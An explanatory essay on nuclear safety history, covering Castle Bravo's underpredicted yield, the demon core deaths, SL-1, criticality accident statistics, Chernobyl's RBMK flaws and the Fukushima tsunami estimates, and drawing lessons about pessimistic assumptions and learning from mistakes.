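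The physicists acknowledged that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about the first test rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

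The often-quoted three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe has a weaker basis. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have halted the tests if the chance had been higher than that, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 report gives a ratio of energies, not a probability, and a safety factor of 1.6 does not measure the chance that someone left out a reaction. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California, concluded that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

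### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos physicists left out a reaction when they designed the hydrogen bomb for the Castle Bravo test. The United States exploded it at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the forecast at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at 5 to 6.

The fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The designers were counting on this tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. They expected the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But when tritium and deuterium fuse, they release very fast neutrons, which can break lithium-7 into helium and tritium too. The bomb therefore had far more tritium than planned, which led to more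 fusion and more fast neutrons. The neutrons also split uranium in the casing around the fuel. This fission supplied 10 of the 15 megatons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and most of the radioactive fallout.

The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached people on Rongelap and other atolls to the east, American servicemen, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The Rongelap islanders stayed in the fallout for about two days before the Navy moved them, and many later developed thyroid disease. Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and that the number of deaths is disputed. The yield was only part of the cause. A 6-megaton bomb of this type would also have produced a great deal of fallout, and the wind carried the fallout towards inhabited islands.

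Bravo showed that solid fuel worked, and the weapon exceeded its specification. But the attempt to predict and contain the explosion was among the worst failures of the nuclear age.

Nielsen is glad that physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right, rather than the reverse. Two calculations are too few to show how often such calculations fail, but the methods differed. The physicists who studied the atmosphere used pessimistic values for each unknown and checked whether their conclusion still held, while Bravo's designers relied on a best estimate. If the designers had also calculated the yield with lithium-7 reacting freely, they would have had reason to clear a larger area. They could also have tested their assumption about lithium-7 on a small scale, by firing fast neutrons at it from an accelerator. However, pessimistic assumptions don't protect against reactions that nobody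 has thought to include.

### A brick and a screwdriver

Los Alamos used Fermi's method to measure how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed. At the start of the project nobody knew how many neutrons plutonium released per fission. The physicists estimated the critical mass of uranium by extrapolating from measurements of small spheres. Hutchinson and colleagues found that these estimates were widely scattered and settled near the modern value of 46 kilograms only as the spheres got bigger. The wartime formula for how critical mass depends on density was also wrong, with an exponent of 1.4 instead of 2. The mistake did little harm because the team kept measuring as more metal arrived.

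Their method of assembly was much more dangerous. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, raising k. As he held the last brick over the stack, his neutron counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He pulled his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the pile. He pushed it off, but he had received about 5 sieverts, and he died in September. He had the warning in time, but because he was holding the brick above the core, dropping it raised k. A part raised from below would have fallen away from the core instead.

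Nine months later Louis Slotin was showing colleagues an experiment with the same core. He lowered a beryllium shell over it, holding one edge up with the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin separated the halves, probably within half a second, but received about 21 sieverts and died nine days later. The seven others in the room received between 0.4 and 3.6 sieverts and survived the accident.

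According to Atlas Obscura's *The Nuclear 'Demon Core' That Killed Two Scientists*, Slotin had done this many times before, and Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing it. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) describes how he swam in a reactor pool at Oak Ridge over a weekend to make repairs, an earlier sign of his attitude to risk. His clean record was poor evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even 40 demonstrations without a slip are compatible with a 7% chance of a slip each time.

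After Slotin's death, Los Alamos ended hand assembly and moved its operators a quarter of a mile away. Its critical experiments had seven more accidents between 1951 and 1962, but none hurt anyone. Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos recalls in a foreword to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) that the person at the controls during the first of these cried out "a disaster!" The physicists were still making mistakes, but they could learn from them because the mistakes no longer killed anyone.

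### The SL-1 explosion

SL-1 was a small Army reactor in Idaho, designed to run for three years with little attention. It needed extra uranium to last that long, so strips containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, were used to offset the surplus. Some of these strips bowed and apparently corroded, and the control rods tended to stick. On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting the rod drives after a holiday shutdown. On the best available evidence, one of them pulled the central rod out by hand as fast as he could, for reasons that remain unknown.

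The reactor went prompt critical, with a period of about 4 milliseconds. Its power peaked at around 20,000 megawatts, over 6,000 times its rated output, before boiling water stopped the reaction. The steam threw the water upwards as a single slug, which lifted the reactor vessel some nine feet. Two men died at once and the third about two hours later. The poor state of the core probably did not contribute to the accident. The design allowed a single rod, moved by hand, to make the reactor prompt critical. Later reactors had to stay shut down even with their most effective rod fully out.

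Engineers already knew that quickly removing such a rod could destroy a reactor. In July 1954, at the same Idaho site, they had deliberately shot a control rod out of a small reactor called BORAX-I. They expected to melt about 4% of the fuel plates and release 80 megajoules of energy. The reactor released 135 megajoules and blew apart, throwing a one-ton control mechanism about 30 feet into the air. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, not much better than Bravo's 2.5, but nobody was near enough to be hurt.

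In 1962 another Idaho team tried to approach the same kind of explosion gradually. Tests with periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds bent some of the fuel plates and melted a little of the fuel, in line with earlier, gentler tests. At 3.2 milliseconds the nuclear reaction again behaved almost exactly as predicted, but about 15 milliseconds after it ended, molten fuel met the water and caused a steam explosion that destroyed the core. Fermi's small steps had worked because he knew from theory where the threshold was and his measurements changed smoothly as he approached it. The Idaho team also took small steps, but the quantities it was extrapolating gave no sign of the threshold ahead.

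### Sixty accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues list 60 accidents in which a chain reaction grew when nobody intended it to, or grew much more than planned. They leave out large power reactors such as Chernobyl. Counting their list by decade gives:

| Decade | Experiments and small reactors | Processing plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1950s | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| 1960s | 13 | 11 | 24 |
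| 1970s | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1980s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990s | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(One Canadian accident, from around 1950, appears under the 1950s.) Twelve people died in the first group and nine in the second. These are counts rather than rates, because there is no record of how many experiments were done each decade. Part of the fall after the 1960s may reflect fewer experiments.

The evidence of improvement is better for processing plants, where workers handle uranium and plutonium in tanks and pipes and never intend to start a chain reaction. There were 15 accidents in the nine years from 1957 to 1965 and six in the next 34 years, so the yearly rate fell to about a tenth. The clean record of the first decade was misleading because plants then handled only small amounts of material. McLaughlin and colleagues credit the fall after 1965 to safer vessels, written standards and specialist staff.

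Hardly any of these accidents happened because the theory was missing. The physics known at the time could explain all 22 plant accidents, and none resulted from a safety analyst's faulty calculation. All had several causes, and equipment failure was at most a minor one. People exceeded limits, misheard a laboratory result over the telephone, or emptied the wrong bottle into a tank.

Working in small steps helped only when people kept doing it and could trust their instruments. At Vinča in Yugoslavia in 1958, experimenters raised the water in a reactor tank bit by bit and watched for their detectors to level off, the same sign Fermi had relied on. Two detectors leveled off because they had reached the top of their range, while the power was still climbing. Someone noticed the smell of ozone, a sign of intense radiation. All six people present received large doses, and one died. At Moscow's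 Kurchatov Institute in May 1971, a team followed the stepwise method correctly, adding fuel rods a few at a time and plotting the inverse count. They finished the experiment safely, then drained the tank through a fast emergency valve instead of the usual slow one. The base plate sagged, the rods fanned out to a spacing at which a chain reaction needed far fewer rods, and two people died.

Changing the shape of the vessels protected plant workers even when they made mistakes. A tall, narrow vessel lets so many neutrons escape through its sides that the solution in it cannot normally become critical, even when someone overfills it. When the accidents began, nearly all the vessels in Soviet plants were wide, because wide ones held more. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. The last criticality accident recorded in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents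 in the Workplace* (2020) happened at Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999. Workers there bypassed a narrow column and poured buckets of uranium solution into a wide tank, and two of them died.

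## Chernobyl

Soviet fuel plants had switched to vessels that tolerated mistakes, but the designers of the RBMK, a large Soviet power reactor, relied on operators to keep it out of states in which it could explode, and did not tell them about all of those states. On 26 April 1986, an RBMK exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine. The station was about 130 km north of Kyiv and had four RBMKs, according to *Chernobyl*, an account by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

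Much of what is publicly known about the causes comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The report, which engineers call INSAG-7, reprints the findings of a 1991 Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg.

### How the reactor worked

The core of an RBMK is a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. About 1,660 vertical tubes run through it, each holding uranium fuel. Water enters the tubes at the bottom and boils on its way up, and the steam drives two turbines. As in Chicago Pile-1, the graphite slows the neutrons. The water carries off the heat but also absorbs some of the neutrons. No other power reactors combine a graphite moderator with water cooling, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*.

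Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons. When more of the water boils, more neutrons survive and the multiplication factor k goes up. The power then rises, which boils more water. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and say such a reactor has a positive void coefficient. Most Western power reactors use their cooling water, instead of graphite, to slow neutrons, so boiling leaves the neutrons too fast to split much uranium and the reaction weakens.

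The effect of losing water on k depended on the age of the fuel. In a fresh RBMK core, losing all the water would have lowered k by twice the gap between critical and prompt critical. As the fuel burned up, operators removed the extra neutron absorbers that had come with the first load, and losing the water would then have raised k by four or five times that gap. The designers had calculated that k would rise by twice the gap at first, then fall as the last of the water went, so that the reactor would shut itself down. From 1973 onwards, measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, showed that the void coefficient was drifting far from its design value, but nobody resolved the discrepancy. Shteynberg's commission traced the high values to a wish to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

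At high power a second effect kept the reactor stable, because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. At low power the water contained little steam, so a small rise in power could increase the amount of steam many times. The designers had made no calculations for operation below half power and had set no minimum power for running the reactor.

The other flaw was in the control rods. Each had a section that absorbed neutrons and, hanging below it, a section of graphite. When the operators pulled the rod up, the graphite kept water out of the channel, so moving the rod had a larger effect. But the graphite was only 4.5 metres long, so with the rod fully out it sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end. When the rod started down, its absorbing section entered the top of the core while the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer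 neutrons than water, so k rose there. In a core this tall, the top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors, and a surge at the bottom could outweigh the drop at the top.

The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. A 1965 draft of the design had avoided the problem by making the absorbers and the graphite the same length as the core's height. It also included 68 emergency rods, compared with 24 in Chernobyl's fourth reactor.

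Rods that were already partly inserted did not have this flaw, because they started absorbing more neutrons as soon as they moved. Operators therefore needed to keep a reserve of them in the core. Under their instructions, they needed the chief engineer's permission to let the reserve fall below the equivalent of 26 fully inserted rods, and they had to shut the reactor down at 15. But they thought the reserve was for keeping the power even across the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. Calculations after the accident showed that with a reserve of seven rods, pressing the shutdown button would raise k for the first eight seconds.

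### The night of the test

The accident happened during a test of a safety system. If the station lost its outside electricity supply, its cooling pumps would need power until the diesel generators took over, and the designers had proposed drawing that power from a turbine as it slowed down. The fourth reactor went into service in December 1983, although no one had shown that this worked. A test the year before the accident had failed because the turbine's power faded too quickly, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, and engineers wanted to try new voltage regulators.

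Lowering the power of any reactor causes a problem called xenon poisoning. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a very strong neutron absorber. At full power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, the iodine made earlier keeps decaying into xenon, but fewer neutrons are available to destroy it. The xenon builds up, k falls, and operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor running.

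| Time | Event | Rods in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators start to reduce power | 31 |
| 03:47 | Heat output reaches 1,600 MW, half of full power | |
| 07:10 | Xenon has built up and operators have pulled out rods | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | Operators disconnect the emergency cooling for the test; the Kyiv grid controller asks them to postpone it | |
| 23:10 | Power reduction resumes | 26 |
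| 26 April, 00:28 | Power falls from about 500 MW to 30 MW during a switch between control systems | |
| 01:03 | Power is steady at 200 MW; the test plan called for 700 MW | |
| 01:07 | All eight main pumps are running | |
| 01:22:30 | Computer records the state of the core | 8 |
| 01:23:04 | Operators shut off steam to the turbine and the test begins | |
| 01:23:40 | The reactor engineer presses the emergency shutdown button | |
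| 01:23:43 | Alarms show power rising fast, past 530 MW | |
| 01:23:49 | Alarm shows that a fuel tube has burst | |
| 01:24 | Engineer's log records severe shocks and rods stuck partway down | |

The drop to 30 MW after midnight did far more harm than the nine-hour postponement. By 23:10 much of the first build-up of xenon had gone, and the reserve was back at 26 rods. The morning figure of 13.2 was unreliable because the computer program had left out 12 rods. After the drop, xenon built up again, and the operators pulled out nearly all the rods to get back to 200 MW. They probably did not know how small the reserve had become. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes, and analysts worked out the figure of eight rods only after the accident.

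For 36 seconds the test went roughly as expected. Four of the eight pumps slowed and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15%, which made a little more steam, but the power stayed steady and no alarm required action. Nobody has established why the engineer then pressed the button. He may have been shutting the reactor down for scheduled maintenance.

Almost all the rods were at the top, and as they started down together, the reaction grew in the lower part of the core. In one set of calculations, the total power rose about thirtyfold in a few seconds. Fuel in the hottest tubes broke up and turned the water to steam, and the tubes burst. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst tubes. Steam from three or four was enough to lift the 2,000-tonne lid, and the rising lid tore open the remaining tubes and jammed the rods. As water flashed to steam throughout the core, the void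 effect became dominant, and the reactor ran away on prompt neutrons.

This account rests partly on models that are very sensitive to the starting conditions. In one, changing the initial distribution of power by up to 20% makes power rise either 31-fold or 64-fold after 6.5 seconds. The institute that had designed the reactor concluded in 1990 that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and suggested a further cause such as steam in the pumps. It had a stake in the answer, and a study involving the pumps' designers found that the pumps had kept delivering water until the surge. The Kurchatov Institute, which had supervised the reactor's physics, compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, and only the effect of the rods matched. INSAG considered the rods the most likely cause but left the question open. A burst tube or a failed pump could have set off much the same accident.

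### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first Leningrad RBMK damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel tube. The following May, the ministry that had built the reactor set up a commission, whose members understood that the design was at fault. The Kurchatov Institute told them that the RBMK needed an additional, faster shutdown system. The Leningrad operators had also been running with a reserve well below 15 rods. Nobody told the people in charge of the other RBMKs the real explanation, and the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened.

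Physicists found the flaw in the rods in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. They found it at the same time in the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, which later exploded. In December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a drop in power could raise k, and that further analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". In February 1984 the chief designer's organisation wrote to all the RBMK stations that it intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods.

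It never made the change. Many of those who knew of the flaw apparently believed that the conditions in which it mattered would never arise. The proposed limit was also too weak, because it would have allowed a reserve of only three to five rods. Managers at Chernobyl had a letter about the problem, but the operators' instructions stayed the same, with no warning that the shutdown button could add power.

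The way the Soviet Union organised nuclear power made this kind of failure likely. One ministry was responsible for the reactor's design and another ran the stations. Until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety was part of the design ministry. According to Shteynberg's commission, that body had approved plans for Chernobyl that broke the country's own rules. Those rules said that if a rise in power could ever cause a further rise, the designers had to prove that the reactor was still safe. The designers offered no proof and did not list the violations, so nobody drew up measures to compensate for them.

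### Two inquiries

A correct explanation was available within a week of the explosion. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led a group studying RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the control rods and the void coefficient. Experts at the Ministry of Power reached similar conclusions by the end of May. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings that attributed the accident entirely to staff errors. He had a conflict of interest, because his institute had been the reactor's scientific manager.

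The chemist Valery Legasov presented the Soviet account to experts in Vienna that August. INSAG relied on that account for its first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group knew about the void coefficient but not about the flaw in the rods. It could not check what the operators' rules had said, found the Soviet explanation plausible, and did not look for another. Six years later, it re-examined the charges.

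| What INSAG said of the operators in 1986 | What it concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They broke a ban on running below 700 MW | There was no such ban |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
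| They ran with too few rods in reserve | They did, but nobody had explained the danger |

INSAG still criticized the operators. When they couldn't reach 700 MW, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping, and INSAG called this the most reprehensible of their actions. It also objected to how casually the staff had left the emergency cooling off for half a day. But it now put much more weight on the reactor's design, and on a weak "safety culture" among designers, managers and regulators as well as operators.

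Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for the accident, thought INSAG had still not gone far enough. In Nuclear Engineering International he disputed its claim that the high flow of water had made the core unstable. He said he had told the agency in 1987 that this was wrong. He had an obvious interest in the matter, though INSAG had by then accepted several of the operators' other objections.

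A wrong diagnosis delays learning because people fix what they think failed. If they blame indiscipline for destroying the reactor, they will tighten discipline and see no need to examine the control rods. After the 1975 accident, a wrong diagnosis delayed learning in the Soviet Union by more than ten years. People who believed that a single faulty tube was to blame had no reason to redesign the shutdown system, and the designers who knew otherwise did not insist on a redesign.

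The false diagnosis in 1986 did less to delay fixes to the RBMKs themselves. Less than six weeks after the explosion, Soviet engineers announced changes to the control rods and the core, which would have made little sense if the staff alone had been to blame. People outside the country learned more slowly. Western analysts found that the void coefficient alone could not easily explain so large a surge, and suggested the rods as a second cause. Soviet experts admitted the flaw only in 1987. According to Nuclear Engineering International, many Western nuclear professionals had meanwhile endorsed the story of human error while trying to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. As late as 1991, Shteynberg's commission complained that no Soviet organisation had published a full, well-supported account of the accident.

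### The number of deaths

Two workers died in the explosion or soon after, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of acute radiation sickness within months. These figures are well established.

The clearest later effect is thyroid cancer in people who were children at the time. They drank fresh milk containing iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer in Regions Affected by the Chernobyl Accident* (2018), by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, counts nearly 20,000 cases from 1991 to 2015 among people in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated regions of Russia who were under 18 in 1986. The committee attributes about a quarter of these, some 5,000 cases, to radiation, but its estimates range from 7% (1,400 cases) to at least 50% (10,000). The rest would have occurred anyway as the group grew older, or were found because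 doctors were looking harder. Fifteen people had died of the disease by 2005.

The evidence that radiation caused many of these cancers is strong. Children born after 1986, once the iodine had decayed, showed no increase. In the Russian regions, researchers attributed 60% of the cases to radiation among those who were under five at the time of the accident, but only 3% among those aged 10 to 17. Fred Mettler, a radiologist who contributed to an earlier UN report, told the American broadcaster VOA that the accident had caused most of the roughly 6,800 cases known by then, and that most had been preventable. His estimate is similar in number to the committee's, which was a quarter of 20,000 cases.

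The death tolls for other cancers are only projections. Most assume that harm is proportional to dose, however small, and they differ mainly in whom they include. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three countries, projected up to 4,000 deaths among about 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. The World Health Organization added some 5,000 among about five million people in less contaminated areas. A team led by Elisabeth Cardis at the International Agency for Research on Cancer projected about 16,000 deaths across most of Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Critics of the UN figures used a worldwide dose of 600,000 person-sieverts, which gives 30,000 to 60,000 deaths at a 5 to 10% risk of fatal cancer per sievert.

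If very small doses are harmless, most of the deaths projected for distant countries would not occur. The UN committee has declined to make projections for low doses because it considers the uncertainty too great. Counting deaths will not settle the question, because about a quarter of the Forum's 600,000 people, or 150,000, would be expected to die of cancer anyway, and 4,000 more would be an increase of less than 3%.

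Alexey Yablokov and colleagues compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions, attributed the difference to Chernobyl, and estimated that the accident had caused 985,000 deaths by 2004. This method works only if the regions were otherwise alike, which is doubtful because the Soviet Union collapsed during those years and death rates rose for many other reasons.

### What changed in the other reactors

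Soviet engineers first made the changes they could make quickly. They reset the rods so that even a fully raised one reached 1.2 metres into the core, increased the minimum reserve from 15 rods to 30, and banned steady running below 700 MW. They also put extra absorbers in the core to reduce the void coefficient, 30 at first and later about 80 (Kubarev 1993). Because the absorbers took up neutrons, the fuel had to be enriched to 2.4% uranium-235 instead of 2%. INSAG warned that operators would lose the benefit if they used the richer fuel to run each load for longer, the practice that had made the coefficient so high.

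New control rods left no water below the graphite and went in within 12 seconds instead of 18. A separate system of 24 fast rods could, in under 2.5 seconds, lower k by twice the gap between critical and prompt critical. The designers calculated that this was enough even if the core lost all its water. The control room got a display of the reserve, and operators needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection. INSAG relied on Soviet officials for much of this information. The reactors still lacked the strong sealed building that surrounds most Western reactors.

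No RBMK has exploded since. One of the triggers that INSAG had worried about occurred in March 1992, when a faulty valve cut the water to a fuel tube at Leningrad and the tube burst. Some radioactivity escaped, but the reactor shut down safely. Ukraine closed the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000, and Lithuania closed Ignalina in 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Seven RBMKs were still running at the end of 2025, all in Russia, which is replacing them with VVERs, a pressurised-water type. World Nuclear News' *Smolensk's planned new units get environmental approval* (2026) reports on two VVERs planned for the RBMK site at Smolensk, and its *Steam generators progress for Leningrad II and MBIR* (2026) reports on equipment for a new reactor at the Leningrad site.

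The RBMKs' record of no explosions since Chernobyl is weaker evidence that the repairs worked than it seems. By a rough count from start-up and closure dates, RBMKs had run for about 85 reactor-years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and ran for nearly 500 more by the end of 2025. Even if the risk had never changed, a single explosion over the whole period would have had about a 15% chance of falling in the first 85 reactor-years. By the rule of three, nearly 500 reactor-years without an explosion are compatible with a rate as high as one explosion per 160 reactor-years. The physics is better evidence, because engineers removed the water that the graphite used to displace and measured the void coefficient again after adding the absorbers.

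## Fukushima

When three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the oldest had run for almost 40 years, and engineers had studied Chernobyl for nearly 25 years and the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for more than 30. The plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It had six boiling water reactors, in which the same water slows the neutrons, cools the fuel and drives the turbines as steam. Three were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. Sensors detected the shaking, and the control rods went in and stopped the chain reactions, as they should have done at Chernobyl, but all three cores still melted.

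### Heat after shutdown

When a uranium nucleus splits, most of the fragments are radioactive, and they keep releasing energy as they decay. Nobody can switch off this decay heat, which is about 6 or 7% of a reactor's full heat output just after shutdown, a little over 1% after an hour and about 0.5% after a day. Units 2 and 3 each produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat at full power, so a day after shutdown each still gave off about 12 megawatts, enough to boil away about 16 tonnes of cold water an hour.

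If nobody replaces the water, its level falls and the fuel overheats. Above about 1,200°C, the zirconium tubes around the fuel react quickly with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. At Three Mile Island, the chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the cooling water, and decay heat melted about half the core. The industry had therefore known for decades what would happen to a reactor without cooling.

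Most cooling systems need electricity. Fukushima Daiichi took its power from the grid and had 13 diesel generators in case the grid failed. It also had batteries for instruments and valves in case the diesels failed too. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the batteries allowed the plant to withstand a station blackout, the loss of all alternating current, for eight hours. Under Japan's official guidelines, designers did not need to plan for a long blackout, on the assumption that someone would soon repair the power lines or restart a generator.

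The earthquake cut every power line into the plant, and the backup diesel generators started as designed. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls held it back. The second came ten minutes after that and ran up to a height of 14 to 15 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, which cooled most of the diesels, and flooded the buildings behind them. The other three diesels were air-cooled. Two of them apparently came through undamaged, but the water had soaked their switchgear in a basement, so they could not deliver power. The third, at Unit 6, stood on higher ground and kept running. At Units 1, 2 and 4 the water also reached the batteries or their connections. The flooding had therefore disabled nearly all the backups.

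### From blackout to explosions

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which could cool the reactor for eight hours without pumps. Steam flowed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor by gravity. After the earthquake it cooled the reactor so fast that the operators kept stopping it to protect the steel vessel, as their procedures required. It happened to be off when the tsunami struck. The power failure then apparently closed another set of valves, which the operators could neither see nor open from the control room, and they could not restart the condenser.

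Fire engines began pumping water into Unit 1 at 04:00 the next morning. For over five hours, the only supply was a single truck that carried one tonne of water and had to keep returning to a tank to refill, while decay heat could boil off roughly ten tonnes an hour.

By midnight the pressure in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, had passed its design limit. Workers needed to vent it, which meant releasing radioactive gas, but they had no compressed air for the valves and faced high radiation when they tried to open them by hand. Venting took 14.5 hours from the site manager's order. At 15:36 on 12 March hydrogen exploded in the upper part of the building. The blast damaged the temporary power supply and seawater line that crews had connected only minutes before.

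Unit 3 still had working batteries, so its operators could read their instruments. A pump driven by the reactor's steam ran for 20.5 hours, and an emergency pump then ran for 14. Early on 13 March the operators feared that this second pump would break and leak radioactive steam, so they turned it off, expecting to switch to a diesel fire pump. But the fire pump worked only at low pressure, the relief valves would not open, and the pressure in the reactor quickly rose too high for the fire pump. Workers later got the valves open with batteries taken from cars. The Unit 3 building exploded the next morning.

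That explosion also closed a vent line that workers had prepared for Unit 2. Unit 2's steam-driven pump was designed to run for at least four hours in an emergency. It ran for almost three days, mostly with nobody able to control it, and failed around 13:00 on 14 March. Seawater did not reach the reactor until that evening. Nobody managed to vent the containment, which failed. At 09:00 on 15 March, instruments at the main gate recorded nearly 12 millisieverts an hour, the highest reading there since the accident began. Earlier that morning the Unit 4 building had also exploded, though its reactor held no fuel. Investigators traced the hydrogen to Unit 3, which shared an exhaust stack with Unit 4.

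Trouble at one reactor repeatedly worsened conditions at the next. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) points out that standard risk assessments leave out this kind of spread because they treat each reactor as a single unit in ideal surroundings.

TEPCO had applied some earlier lessons at Fukushima Daiichi before the accident. After a 2007 earthquake flooded part of another TEPCO plant, the company added an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fitting through which fire engines could pump water. Both were ready by 2010, and the staff depended on them during the accident. An older improvement allowed Units 5 and 6 to share power, so the one surviving diesel generator eventually helped cool both reactors, but Units 1 to 4 had no link to it.

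### Estimates of the tsunami

A plant's design basis is the worst set of conditions it is built to withstand. At Fukushima Daiichi, the design basis for tsunamis was a wave of 3.1 metres. The builders dug the site down from about 35 metres above sea level, and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at about 10 metres.

| Estimate or measurement | Height |
|---|---|
| Original design, from a 1960 wave at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
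| Capacity of the seawalls in 2011 | 5.5 m |
| TEPCO's 2009 estimate by the standard Japanese method | 6.1 m |
| Estimate from traces of a tsunami in 869 | about 9 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation of 2008 | about 15 m |
| Wave of 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

The 1960 wave came from an earthquake in Chile. The designers had no record of a large earthquake directly offshore, and they took this as support for the low figure. The support was weak because, by the rule of three, even 400 years without such an earthquake would be compatible with one every 130 years or so. The designers had also chosen a narrow reference class. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another, as it does off Japan. But Japanese seismologists judged their own trench mainly by its history and expected nothing much above magnitude 8.

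Geologists had meanwhile found evidence of earlier tsunamis. In 869 the Jogan earthquake sent a tsunami over the Sendai plain, north of the plant, that left a layer of sand several kilometres inland. Similar, older layers lay beneath it. A team led by Koji Minoura of Tohoku University estimated in 2001 that such waves came every 800 to 1,100 years, which made another one possible at any time. A seismologist raised the Jogan tsunami at a government safety panel in 2009. TEPCO estimated from the deposits that a similar tsunami would reach about 9 metres, which would have flooded the shoreline pumps but stopped just short of the main buildings.

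The higher estimate drew on a 2002 assessment by a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which judged that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers modelled a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and calculated a wave of more than 15 metres.

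Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, heard the result that June. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method before the company acted on the result. The society's existing method assumed that no such earthquake would occur off Fukushima, and experts disagreed about the new model, so asking for a review was reasonable in itself. But the review was still going on in March 2011, and the only notable change at the plant had been to raise pump motors after the 2009 estimate. The IAEA faulted TEPCO for taking no interim measures, and the regulator for not demanding any. Watertight doors, or a few generators and spare batteries uphill, would have cost far less than a new seawall, and engineers could have installed them without settling the scientific argument.

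### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, owned by another company, Tohoku Electric, was about 60 km nearer the epicentre. A wave of about 13 metres reached it, and all three reactors shut down safely.

Tohoku Electric had no better records when it chose the site. Its survey suggested a tsunami of about 3 metres, almost the same as at Fukushima. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president on the company's planning committee, argued for building much higher, reportedly with the tsunami of 869 in mind. The company built the plant at 14.8 metres. Like the physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the air, the planners assumed conditions much worse than their best estimate.

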